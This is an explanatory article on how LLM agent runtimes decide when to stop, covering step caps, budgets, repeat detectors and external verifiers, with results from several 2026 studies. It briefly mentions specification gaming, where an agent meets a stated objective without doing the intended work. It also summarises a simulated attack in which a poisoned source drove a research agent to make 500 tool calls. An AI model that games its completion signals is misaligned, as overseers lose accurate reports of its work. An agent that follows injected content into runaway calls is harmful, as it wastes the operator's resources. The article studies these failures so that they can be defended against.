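# Proxy measures of progress and stopping conditions in LLM agents

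## What makes an LLM agent stop?

An LLM agent is a large language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and choosing what to do next. People use agents for jobs that take many actions, such as repairing a program or resolving a fault on a customer's phone line. A chatbot's reply ends when the model stops writing, but an agent's loop has no such natural end, so something must decide after each pass whether to continue. Something must also decide whether the task counts as done. These are separate decisions, though much agent software uses one signal for both.

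Ideally that signal would be useful progress on the task, but most tasks offer no direct way to measure it. Developers therefore use the number of passes the agent has made, how often it has repeated a call, how much text it has generated, or its own announcement that it has finished. Each of these can serve as a proxy measure, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A count of passes is exact, and becomes a proxy only when someone treats it as a measure of effort, progress or lack of progress. An agent can also satisfy such a measure without doing the work, sometimes by mistake and sometimes through specification gaming, which is behaviour that meets the stated objective but not what its author intended.

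### One pass through the loop

The runtime is the program around the model. It executes the model's tool calls, keeps the counts and ends the loop. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first model call to the stop.

At the start of a run, the runtime assembles the context from the instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. It sends the context to the model as tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example "read file" and the file's name. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the runtime does so and adds the result to the context. The runtime then either calls the model again or stops. A step is one model response plus the execution of any tool calls in it.

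*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as repeating until the task completes or the run reaches a bound. If no effective bound covers the feedback path, the cycle can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely.

In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude models, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first step, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. The fourth response is text with no tool call, which ends the loop. The agent takes four steps but makes five tool calls, because the second and third steps have two each. A cap of two steps would have ended the run before the edit.

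Anthropic calls these steps "turns", but the word has other meanings. In Anthropic's documentation of `/goal`, a command that keeps an agent working towards a stated condition, a turn lasts until the model would hand control back to the user, and it can contain many tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's kit, treats a whole run as one logical turn of a conversation, but also describes a setting, `max_turns`, that limits the turns within a run. A limit of 20 turns can therefore allow very different amounts of work.

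### Three kinds of stop signal

A stop signal is whatever the runtime reads to decide whether to continue the loop. It can come from the model, from the runtime's counters, or from a check outside both.

The most common signal from the model is a response with no tool calls. Under OpenAI's rule, such a response is the final output if it contains text of the desired type. A more explicit design gives the model a dedicated completion tool. Vercel's *Loop Control*, a guide to another widely used kit, shows a tool named `done` that has no code to execute, so the loop stops when the model calls it. If a setting also forces a tool call at every step, the model can finish only by calling `done`. Some runtimes instead check for a fixed phrase in the generated text. Vercel's guide includes a custom condition that stops the loop once the text contains "ANSWER:". The runtime evaluates this condition,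 but the signal still comes from the model because the model generates the text.

Counters can stop an agent using only a record of its activity. The runtime can count steps, and Vercel's standard agent stops after 20 by default to guard against runaway loops and their cost. The runtime can also count repeated tool calls by comparing each call with recent ones, add up tokens or their cost, or measure elapsed time. Anthropic's runtime compares spending with the budget only after a response arrives, because the response includes its own token usage. A run can therefore exceed its cap by the cost of that response, and by more if subagents are still running. OpenAI's runtime raises an exception at the step limit, but a developer can install a handler that returns a prepared message as the final output instead, so a downstream program receives what looks like an ordinary answer.

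An external check, or verifier, looks at the result and does not rely on the agent's own statement. The simplest is a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop and sends it back to work if they fail; Anthropic's kit supports this. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter check for question-answering agents. The agent submits its answer with references to recorded tool results, and a deterministic program recomputes the answer from those results before it allows the agent to finish.

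In Anthropic's `/goal`, a second model reads the user's condition and the conversation after each turn, then returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. Because this judge is separate from the agent, the agent doesn't rule on its own work. But the judge runs no commands and opens no files, so its only evidence is what the agent has brought into the conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) lists a maximum number of turns among the stop criteria of such a loop, and users set one by writing "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition. The agent then reports its progress against that clause and the second model judges it from the conversation, so the limit depends on a model's reading of a report rather than on a counter.

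Working runtimes usually combine several signals to decide when to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a runtime with four stopping conditions: a call to a completion tool, a text reply with no tool call and no error, three consecutive failed recovery attempts, and a configurable step limit. If items remain on the task list when the agent signals completion, the runtime first prompts it to deal with them. A repeat detector (a rule that halts or warns an agent when the same call, result or pattern recurs) checks the 20 most recent calls.

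### What seventeen frameworks do

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) mainly studies whether models report their progress accurately, and finds that at many points in a task they do not. An appendix surveys seventeen agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build runtimes, to establish how each framework's loop determines whether to continue and where the signal for that comes from. Wang, Wang and Wu fixed the categories before collecting any data, and recorded a primary source, a quotation and a date for each framework.

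In their canonical use, thirteen of the seventeen frameworks rely on a signal from the model to stop. LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel and Dify leave the decision to their own code. CrewAI documents a cap on iterations but no criterion for normal completion, so Wang and colleagues left it unclassified.

Wang and colleagues chose frameworks to cover the ecosystem rather than at random, so thirteen in seventeen is not an estimate of how agents in general stop. The share depends on which frameworks are included. Eight of the first twelve (two-thirds) rely on the model. Adding five more in September 2026, all of which rely on the model, raised the share to about three-quarters, though no framework had changed its behaviour. Wang and colleagues claim only that most frameworks in this set relied on the model on the dates they read the documentation.

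The survey has no separate category for external checks. The group in which framework code ends the run includes both hard caps and conditions that a developer writes over the state of the workflow. Such a condition might run a full test suite, or it might only check that the workflow has reached its last step. The survey therefore doesn't show how many developers verify results before a run ends. It classes hard caps as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion".

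Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five runtimes inside deployed products for voice, home automation and coding. All five check the structure of tool calls, and three also cap the number of iterations. Across the two surveys, the default caps range from 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel to 10 in Home Assistant, 20 in Vercel's kit and 500 in the coding agent OpenHands. Some of that spread reflects different jobs, since switching on a lamp takes fewer steps than repairing a program, but each default was chosen without a particular task in view.

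A reply without a tool call may mean that the agent has finished, but the agent may also be asking a question or announcing its next move. In Wang and colleagues' own trials, where such a reply ended the agent's turn, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, and control passed to a user who had nothing to add. OpenHands has a STUCK status, set by a dedicated detector, but it marks these replies as FINISHED, which its code defines as having completed the current task, even when the agent has stopped halfway through.

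### Four questions behind one number

When an agent reaches a limit of 20 steps, its developer may want to know whether the run has cost too much, whether the agent is stuck, whether it has tried hard enough, or whether the task is done. The step count gives a little evidence about each of these, but people readily treat it as the answer to whichever question they have in mind.

A step limit works best as a limit on cost, since every step costs something. It is still a rough one, because reading a large file can use thousands of tokens in a single step, so a budget in tokens or money works better. Cost is convenient to measure because doing so doesn't require understanding the task.

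Whether an agent is stuck depends on whether another attempt would help. *AgentLoop* (2026) splits this into two judgments: whether another round of reasoning is likely to change what the agent has to work with, and whether another tool call is likely to fill a gap or settle a conflict in the evidence. A fixed budget can't be used to make either judgment, and according to *AgentLoop*, workflow boundaries and the model's self-assessment can't be used to make them reliably. Necessary exploration and pointless repetition can look alike from outside. An agent may continue after the evidence has settled, or stop too early and return fragments instead of an answer. Anthropic's `/goal` uses a crude test for lack of progress. If the agent answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the runtime returns control to the user.

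An agent stops prematurely when it ends the run while the task is unfinished and resources remain. The terminal agent's prompts about leftover items address this problem. A step limit cannot, because it sets a maximum amount of work but no minimum.

Whether the task is done depends on the state of the files, the database or the phone line. Liu lists the usual substitutes for checking that state: the model can output "DONE", its checklist can read "APPROVED", a heuristic can detect a long answer after several tool calls, or a second model can rate the answer as plausible. All are easy to produce, and none necessarily identifies which observation supports which claim. Liu also distinguishes "stuck" from "not done". An agent whose answer fails his verifier may still recover, so declaring it stuck requires a separate rule.

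These distinctions matter because an agent that is over budget may need only more money, while one that is stuck would waste the money and needs a new approach. Anthropic's kit makes some of these distinctions by labelling the end of a run as a success or as a particular type of error, with separate labels for the step cap and the spending cap. In the basic loop, though, a run ends normally when a response contains no tool call. Unless a developer adds a check, "success" there means only that the model stopped calling tools before a limit or error ended the run.

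### An invented run of twelve steps

The following run is invented, with round numbers. An agent has to repair one failing test, and every step produces 2,000 output tokens.

| Step | What the agent does | Result | Output tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a file | Contents of the file | 2,000 |
| 2 | Reads a second file | Contents of the file | 4,000 |
| 3 | Reads a third file | Contents of the file | 6,000 |
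| 4 | Edits the code | Edit saved, but wrong | 8,000 |
| 5 | Runs the test | Fails | 10,000 |
| 6 | Runs the same test | Same failure | 12,000 |
| 7 | Runs the same test | Same failure | 14,000 |
| 8 | Runs the same test | Same failure | 16,000 |
| 9 | Edits the code again | Edit saved, and right | 18,000 |
| 10 | Runs the test | Passes | 20,000 |
| 11 | Rereads a file | Contents of the file | 22,000 |
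| 12 | Reports the repair, with no tool call | Loop ends | 24,000 |

The table leaves out input tokens, which also add up in a real run because the model rereads the growing history at each step.

If passing the test is all the task requires, the agent completed it at step 9, saw the evidence at step 10, and reported it at step 12. A runtime that waits for a reply without a tool call stops at step 12, while one that runs the test itself after every edit could have stopped at step 9.

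At step 8, the counters show 8 steps, 16,000 tokens and four identical calls that failed in the same way. The task is unfinished and the agent looks stuck, but it makes the right edit in step 9, which a cap of 8 would have prevented. Anthropic counts the final text reply as a separate step, so with a cap of 11 the runtime would record an error because the agent never got to its report, even though it had repaired the code and the test had passed.

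Step 11, in which the agent reread the file, is harder to judge because its row in the table would be the same whether or not the step was useful. Work is useful if removing it would leave the task less complete or the result less certain. The step qualifies if the agent was checking that the edit had broken nothing else, but if nothing depended on the rereading, it only added 2,000 tokens.

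## What does a limit on steps measure?

A step cap ends a run after a set number of passes through the loop. Frameworks differ in what they count, their default cap, and what they return when a run reaches the cap.

### What happens at the cap

The table compares limits in frameworks from Vercel, OpenAI and LangChain. LangChain's products include LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of steps. The source for OpenAI's default is Tessl's *Core Agents*, a third-party reference to OpenAI's kit.

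| Component | What the cap counts | Default | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel `ToolLoopAgent` | Steps | 20 | Stops and logs a warning |
| Vercel `generateText` and `streamText` | Steps | 1 | Stops |
| Vercel `WorkflowAgent` | Steps | No cap | Stops only if the developer sets a cap |
| OpenAI `Runner` | Turns | 10 | Raises an exception or returns a prepared message |
| LangGraph `recursion_limit` | Steps through the graph | Built in, adjustable | Raises an exception |
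| LangChain model-call limit | Model calls | No cap | Ends the run or raises an exception |
| LangChain tool-call limit | Tool calls | No cap | Blocks further calls and lets the run continue |

Vercel's warning appears only when the default limit of 20 steps stops a loop that could have continued. If a developer explicitly sets the limit to 20, the loop stops at the same point without a warning.

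An exception shows clearly why the agent stopped, but the developer can lose the results. In the OpenAI forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the final output or the last tool result, even though some of the work seemed complete. The developer caught the exception and tried one more iteration, which raised it again. Returning a prepared message instead of raising an exception can also lose the results. The message in OpenAI's example only mentions the limit and asks the user to narrow the request.

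According to LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, the exception in LangGraph often results from an infinite loop, but a complex graph can also reach the limit in normal operation. The developer should fix the code in the first case and raise the limit in the second, but the step count doesn't show which case applies.

Some designs let the agent use what it has already found. By default, LangChain lets a run continue after it reaches the limit on tool calls. The copy of the source code in Supermodel Tools' *ToolCallLimitMiddleware* shows that the runtime blocks only the excess calls, so the model can still write an answer from earlier results. Vercel's kit has a hook that runs before each step. In one example, the hook restricts the agent to a search tool for three steps and an analysis tool for the next three, then forces it to call a summary tool. An agent set up this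 way can answer before it reaches the limit, but it will write a summary whether or not it has searched enough.

### Which loop does the cap cover?

A step limit ends a run only if it applies to the loop that keeps repeating. Suppose one agent writes a report under a limit of 10 steps, and a second agent sends each draft back until one passes. The limit ends each round of writing, but the rounds can continue forever because nothing counts them.

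*When Agents Do Not Stop* introduces IAL-Scan, a program that searches source code for such gaps without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits, because the eight frameworks it covers use different commands for the same operations. It then connects these elements in a graph and looks for cycles, which are paths that lead execution back to an earlier point. A cycle matters if the agent can reach it and repeating it can trigger costly operations or make the stored state grow.

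IAL-Scan identifies what controls whether each such cycle continues: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an exception or some external state. It then checks whether a limit covers that cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on a smaller loop inside the cycle.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 public repositories of agent applications written in Python. The code analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74 findings. Two researchers independently read the code behind each finding, resolved their disagreements, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The most common patterns were retries without a cap (17 cases), repeated tool calls without a cap (16), and multi-agent conversations without a turn limit (14).

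The motivating example is a function in the Bisheng project that handles requests to models from the company Moonshot. The function calls the model and reads a field that gives the reason the response ended. If the field is empty or indicates a tool call, the function calls the model again. When the model asks for a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back. A `break` statement in the code exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool calls. The function has no cap on passes and no time limit, so barring an error, the outer loop ends only when the model returns a different reason for stopping.

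The rest of the program treats this function as a single model call. The surrounding agent's step count would not increase while the function kept calling the model, so the agent could run without limit even with a correctly configured step cap.

The researchers found the 68 failures by reading code, not by observing runaway runs. The model in the Bisheng example may well stop requesting searches after a few passes. The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the repositories, but that isn't an estimate of how common the problem is, because IAL-Scan can miss cases. The figure also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. Checking whether a limit covers the cycle improved the search. Without that check, IAL-Scan found 60 of the 68 failures instead of all 68, and false alarms rose from 6 to 10.

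An attacker can try to exploit a missing limit. In September 2026 the security company Forcepoint simulated an attack on a research agent, and SC Media reported the results. Each time the agent consulted a poisoned source, it received an inflated list of related topics, which it had instructions to investigate. With no limit on calls or search depth, the agent made 500 tool calls, which would cost $10 at an assumed two cents each. A second agent made one call under a call budget, a limit on recursion depth, and a circuit breaker that stops a run when tasks multiply excessively.

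Forcepoint used a simulated lookup instead of a live website, and it had not seen this attack in real use. It chose the ceiling of 500 calls for the demonstration, so the ratio of 500 to 1 applies only to that setup. Because the second agent's three safeguards worked together, the effect of the call budget alone is unknown. The comparison also covers only cost, and an agent that stops after one lookup has done very little research.

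### Scores at 10 steps and at 150

Benchmarks also cap steps so that each test ends, and people then read the scores as measures of ability. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven configurations of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The tasks included arranging furniture to match a picture and finding where the camera was when a picture was taken. Each task had its own cap, between 30 and 80 steps. Overall scores ranged from 38.6 to 50.2 out of 100.

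In a separate analysis, Zhao and colleagues scored the work at checkpoints under caps from 10 to 150 steps, with the same cap for every task. Overall scores were 12.0 to 27.7 points higher at the highest cap than at the lowest, depending on the configuration, and the ranking changed as the cap grew. The smallest gain was larger than the 11.6 points between first and last place in the main results.

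The effect also depended on the task. Scores for finding the camera position rose by 51.3 points on average. Scores for reproducing the motion of objects with moving parts, such as cabinets, changed by anywhere from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1. The choice of cap therefore affects how much each task contributes to differences in the overall score.

These scores were assigned retrospectively, without new runs under each cap. An agent limited to 10 steps from the start might work differently, perhaps by making a rough version of everything first. Each configuration also attempted each case only once in the main study, so some small differences in rank could be due to chance.

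Although scores rose with the cap, the configurations that used more of their allowance in the main study tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.68). Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came first while using 34.3% of its steps. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 Medium scored almost the same, 48.9 and 48.7, though Claude used 82.9% of its steps and GPT used 32.8%. The correlation covers only eleven configurations and no experiment tested its cause, so Zhao and colleagues don't claim that extra steps make results worse. The correlation could also arise because weaker models need more attempts.

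Three runs, chosen because they were easy to read, illustrate the variety. One agent moved every part that should move and stopped at step 19 after four visual checks. Another stopped at step 8 after six edits and no visual checks, and got every scored direction of movement wrong. A third ran to the limit of 80 steps, with 13 visual checks and 12 tool errors, and recovered none of the moving objects.

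### Distance from the goal

A step count is easier to interpret if the minimum number of steps is known. *DetourBench* (2026) uses tasks built so that a program can calculate this minimum. Each task contains a finite set of records and actions, and opening one record can reveal others, which the agent can then open directly. An exhaustive search finds the smallest number of accesses that leads to the correct result. The benchmark sets the limit at 1.5 times that number, rounded up, so a task that needs at least 12 accesses has a limit of 18.

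In *DetourBench*, five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, making 375 runs. Of the 99 runs that failed, 95 exhausted the step budget. Those 95 ended a median of three accesses from the goal, and 47 were within two. Only 7.6% of the steps counted against their budgets were duplicate or invalid accesses. The agents therefore used most of the budget on valid accesses they had not made before, though not all of these were necessary. The figures are consistent with agents checking records that look alike, but *DetourBench* doesn't separate reasonable checks from avoidable ones.

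Three more accesses might not have been enough. The distance is calculated for a searcher that knows the whole task and always picks the right record, while an agent may have to try several. The researchers also used the same multiplier throughout, so their results don't show how many of the 95 runs would have succeeded with a budget of twice the minimum.

The six failed runs on one freight dispatch task all get zero on a pass-or-fail score, but they failed in different ways. The task takes at least 20 accesses, and the budget is 30. In two runs, the agent gave up when it was one access from the goal and had at least four left. In three others, it ran out of budget one to three accesses from the goal. In the last, it committed to the wrong plan and could not recover.

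The minimum also helps compare successful runs. Every model solved a software-policy task on every attempt, and the minimum for that task was 15 accesses. Claude used 17.0 on average and GLM used 21.7. Neither made any duplicate or invalid accesses, so a repeat detector would not have flagged either model. GLM's extra accesses were to unrelated software packages, rejected fixes and release information.

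A high step count may also reflect poor directions. In another DetourBench experiment, four models attempted 40 problems with and without a sentence that named a useful view of the records. The view was available in both versions. Without the sentence, success fell by 41 percentage points and agents read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run. Even among matched pairs in which both runs succeeded, agents took longer routes without the sentence, and the ratio of minimum to actual accesses fell from 0.763 to 0.637.

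### Failure within N steps

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event of interest occurs. If a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. An agent run that reaches its step limit before succeeding is censored in the same way.

Let *T* be the step at which an agent would complete a task with no limit on steps, with *T* infinite if it never would. Under a cap of *N* steps, a completed run gives the value of *T*, but a run that reaches the cap unfinished shows only that *T* > *N*. A benchmark's success rate therefore estimates the probability that *T* ≤ *N*. Reaching the cap doesn't show that the agent is unable to do the task, which would mean that *T* is infinite.

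The mean number of steps in successful runs leaves out the slow runs that the cap cut off, so it can make an agent look faster than it is. Counting those runs as if they had finished at step *N* also makes the mean too low.

A step limit can also reverse the ranking of agents. If one agent solves 50 of 100 tasks within 10 steps and no more after that, while another solves 30 within 10 steps and 80 within 100, the first ranks higher under a cap of 10 and the second under a cap of 100. Each ranking is correct for its cap, and the first agent is the better choice for a developer who can run only 10 steps per task.

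Some failed runs would have failed even with a higher cap. When the DetourBench agents gave up on the freight task with accesses left, they ended the run themselves. The agent that committed to the wrong plan could not have undone that choice with more accesses. These failures are better evidence of a fault in the agent than the 95 that ran out of budget.

### The same work in fewer steps

An agent can also change its step count by batching, or requesting several tool calls in one response. DetourBench counts accesses rather than model responses, so batching doesn't use less of the budget. No run in the benchmark took more than 24 responses, so the freight-task runs that exhausted the budget made their 30 accesses in at most 24 responses.

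The runtime can also change what an agent achieves under the same cap. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in their own runtime and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same step limits. It scored 39.5 overall in their runtime and 34.6 in Claude Code. On animated scenes, it scored 49.9 in their runtime and 27.0 in Claude Code. The two runtimes batch image reading, edits and rendering differently, but they also differ in their prompts and context management, so the gap can't be attributed to batching alone.

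The invented twelve-step repair isolates the effect of batching. In the original run, a cap of 8 steps stops the agent before it makes the correct edit, while a cap of 10 leaves enough steps for the repair and the passing test but not for the report.

Now suppose the agent requests the first three files in a single response. Everything after that happens two steps earlier, so the correct edit comes at step 7, the passing test at step 8 and the report at step 10. A cap of 8 now allows the repair, and a cap of 10 lets the run finish normally. The agent has still read the same files, made the same edits and run the same tests.

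## Do repeated calls show that an agent is stuck?

When an agent makes the same call twice and gets the same result, the second call has usually added nothing. Repeat detectors look for such calls to find agents that have stopped making progress. They take little compute, because comparing two calls requires no understanding of the task, and they can act long before a run reaches its step cap. But agents sometimes repeat a call for good reasons, and they can also fail to make progress without repeating any call exactly.

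### Signatures, windows and thresholds

The runtime computes a signature for each tool call from the tool's name and arguments, and some runtimes also include the result. The signature is usually a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input. The runtime then counts how often the signature has occurred, either in a row or within a window of recent steps. Once the count reaches a threshold, the runtime warns the agent, blocks the call or ends the run.

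The simplest version, given as a formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), counts two calls with the same hash within *W* calls of each other as a loop. That rule fires on the first repeat, which can be too early. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) describe ToolPulse, a program that monitors a coding agent and sends it reminders. They first set it to trigger after two identical calls in a row. In their pilot runs without reminders, one model made two identical calls in a row on three occasions, and each time it did something else at the next step. They raised the threshold to three identical calls in a row.

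The detectors in the table come from five projects. Crush is a coding agent like OpenHands, and its rule is in a source file named *loop_detection.go*. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models and a kit for running agents on them. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, and its rule comes from the guide *Tool-loop detection*. Vstorm's rule comes from *Stuck Loop Detection*, a guide to another agent kit.

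| Detector | What must match | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, repeated action | Tool, action, stated reasoning and result | 4 | Can halt the run |
| OpenHands, repeated error | Action, with an error each time | 3 | Can halt the run |
| OpenHands, alternation | Two action-result pairs in turn | 6 cycles | Can halt the run |
| Crush | All calls and results in a step | More than 5 in the last 10 steps | Flags a loop |
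| OpenRouter | Tool and arguments, or fields the developer picks | Chosen by the developer | Observes, blocks, escalates or stops |
| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments for a warning, results too for a block | 10 to warn, 20 to block | Warns, then blocks |
| Vstorm | Tool and arguments, or tool and result | 3 | Warns by default, can abort |

OpenHands also flags repeated errors from an overfull context and "monologues", which are three consecutive agent messages without user input. Vstorm's separate rule for two alternating calls fires on the second round.

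OpenRouter lets a developer choose among increasingly strong responses to a streak of repeated calls: the runtime can record the streak, refuse the repeated call, run the next turn on a stronger model, or stop the run. According to OpenRouter's guide, if the runtime blocks the call but never stops the run, the agent can keep retrying until some other limit ends it. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI reportedly first sends the model a message telling it to step back, and stops the run only at the second detection. This description comes from source code comments in Koda, a coding agent that copied the approach, not from Google.

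### When the result is part of the signature

A signature that leaves out the result can't distinguish repeated calls that make progress from those that don't. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent as stuck if it makes the same call with the same arguments for three or more turns. Its example is an agent that entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. If each command moved the agent somewhere new, the agent was making progress, but detecting that would require checking the results.

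Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a repeated call as a loop only if its result is also identical to an earlier one. They tested agents on CodeGym, a set of programming problems recast as tasks for tool-using agents. There, 29.9% of the repeated calls by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, returned new information. A detector that compared only the calls would have counted these as loops.

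Programming agents commonly rerun a test after an edit. The command stays the same, but the result changes if the edit had an effect. By default, OpenRouter compares only the inputs of tool calls, and calls to other tools don't reset the count, so each round of editing and testing adds one to the count for the test command. A developer can exempt the tool or specify which fields to compare.

But if the comparison includes results, irrelevant details can make equivalent results look different. If a test prints its running time, Crush gives each run a new signature. OpenClaw ignores metadata such as duration and process number when it compares the results of shell commands.

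Repeated calls with the same result don't always mean that an agent is stuck. An agent waiting for a build to finish may ask for its status ten times and get "running" nine times. An agent that retries after a network fault will get the same error until the connection returns. The signatures in the table don't include the time, so three attempts in one second count the same as three in an hour. OpenClaw has a detector for known polling tools, but it too looks for a lack of change, and a build can progress while its reported status stays the same.

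Detectors that count any use of the same tool, whatever the arguments, give more false alarms. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, notes that such repeats may come from paging through results, fetching several records, or retrying. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes earlier safeguards of this kind as too coarse, and its runtime compares both the tool and the arguments.

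### Loops without exact repeats

An exact comparison misses repeated calls that differ slightly. If an agent adds a fresh timestamp to each call, or searches for the same thing in different words, every call gets a new signature. OpenHands also compares the reasoning stated alongside each action, so the rule can miss a repeated call with the same result if the agent rewords its reasoning.

The window limits which cycles a detector can find. Suppose an agent goes round a cycle of *L* different calls, and the detector needs *k* occurrences of one signature within the last *W* calls. Those *k* occurrences span (*k* − 1)*L* + 1 calls, so the detector can catch the cycle only if

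(*k* − 1)*L* + 1 ≤ *W*.

Crush's rule requires six occurrences within ten steps, which is possible only if the agent repeats a single call (*L* = 1). An agent that alternates between two calls makes each one five times in any ten steps, so it never triggers the rule. A detector that requires three occurrences in a window of 20 can catch cycles of up to nine calls.

Vstorm's check compares each call's tool and result but not its arguments. It therefore catches some varied calls that return no new information, such as three differently worded searches that all return "no results". But three successful edits to different files could also trigger it if each returns "saved".

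Other unproductive runs have no pattern this simple. *SciAgentGym* (2026) tested agents on scientific problems that require several tools. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls and answered 23.4% of the problems correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and answered 41.3%. The weaker models often called similar tools again without reducing their uncertainty. A detector of exact repeats would find little in such runs, just as it would have found few duplicates in the DetourBench runs that exhausted their budgets.

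### A four-repeat rule in the invented run

In the invented twelve-step repair, the same test fails at steps 5 to 8, and the agent makes the right edit at step 9. A rule that halts after four identical calls and results would end the run at step 8, saving 8,000 output tokens but leaving the repair unfinished.

Steps 6 to 8 added nothing, as the rule implies, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the next step will be wasted too. Vstorm's default would send a warning at step 7, which might lead the agent to make the edit sooner or might change nothing. Crush and OpenClaw would not intervene, because four repeats are below their thresholds.

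Raising the threshold to five helps only if the signature includes the result. A detector that ignores results and counts only repeated calls within a window reaches five at step 10, when the agent reruns the test and it passes. If that detector halts the run before the call executes, the run ends after the agent has made the repair but before it gets the passing test result.

### How often agents repeat themselves

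Published rates of looping vary widely, partly because studies count different things as loops. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents in everyday use at Meta. A language model classified about 43,000 runs and found loops in 5.21%, though the definition of a loop also covered similar calls and repeated failed fixes. The rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

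Two studies looked for three identical calls in a row. Yang and colleagues found them in 34 of 1,080 bug-fixing runs (3.1%), all of which had ToolPulse switched on. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports rates of 12.4% for one unnamed model and 28.9% for another.

Rates can be much higher when a single repeated call is enough to count. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) gave Gemini-3-Flash two sets of questions that required several lookups. When the agent planned one step at a time, it repeated a call in 30–45% of cases, and in 66.9% when the search tool returned only its top result. When it planned its calls in advance, it repeated a call in 1.9% of cases on one set and 5.9% on the other.

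How the runtime handles the history also affects repetition. Many runtimes summarise earlier steps to keep the context short. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. They also took 300 points in these runs and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its last completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

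*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that 31% of the failed actions of small-model agents were exact copies of an earlier failure in the same run. Removing a failed call from the history can cause this kind of repetition because it restores the context that led to the call. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will then make the same call again. In that case, the agent may be able to do the task but lack a record of what it has tried.

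A repeated call can also mean that the work is finished. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that automates the analysis of genetic sequencing data. It reports that the agent's open model had trouble recognising when a task was complete and repeated a tool call instead. When this happens, the runtime tells the model to write its summary.

### Do detectors pick out the right runs?

Crush's source file and the guides from OpenHands, OpenRouter, OpenClaw and Vstorm give no error rates, so there is no published basis for preferring a threshold of three over four or six. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 configurations of a coding agent but kept the repeat detector the same in all of them, so the detector's effect remains unmeasured.

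In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) did measure errors, using 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant. They labelled 57 of the runs as containing a bad cycle because either the run hit its recursion limit or the agent kept regenerating information it already had. Recall is the share of bad cycles that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

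| Method in George and colleagues | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequences of calls | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Similar results | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar results | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Counting repeated sequences found about 50 of the 57 bad cycles, but seven in ten of its alarms were false. Comparing results alone did worse, largely because the similarity measure can rate two companies' share-price histories as similar even when they differ substantially. The combined method removed most of the false alarms, but more than a third of its remaining alarms were false. These results come from the best of several thresholds tried on the same runs, so results for a different application would probably be worse.

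Detecting failed runs is harder still. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) rebuilt these methods and measured how often each gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one. The rate was 0.570 for repeated calls and tool sequences and 0.670 for the combined method, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Successful runs also contain repeated calls. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent tested on three benchmarks repeated steps in 159 tasks and still completed 24 of them. Chen and colleagues found that, across six models, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. Looping is therefore a warning sign, though hard tasks may cause both the repeats and the failures.

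### What a warning achieves

An agent can stop repeating a call without making progress on the task. In the ToolPulse runs, three identical calls in a row triggered an alarm 164 times. The agent switched to a different action immediately after 80 of these alarms, but in 60 of those 80 cases it started repeating calls again later in the run. Agents repaired about the same share of bugs with ToolPulse as without it.

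Reminders can also interrupt a sensible recovery. In one pilot task, a testing package was missing, and the agent installed it when it received no reminders. When it did receive reminders, it first tried writing alternative code and returned to the installation only after more failures.

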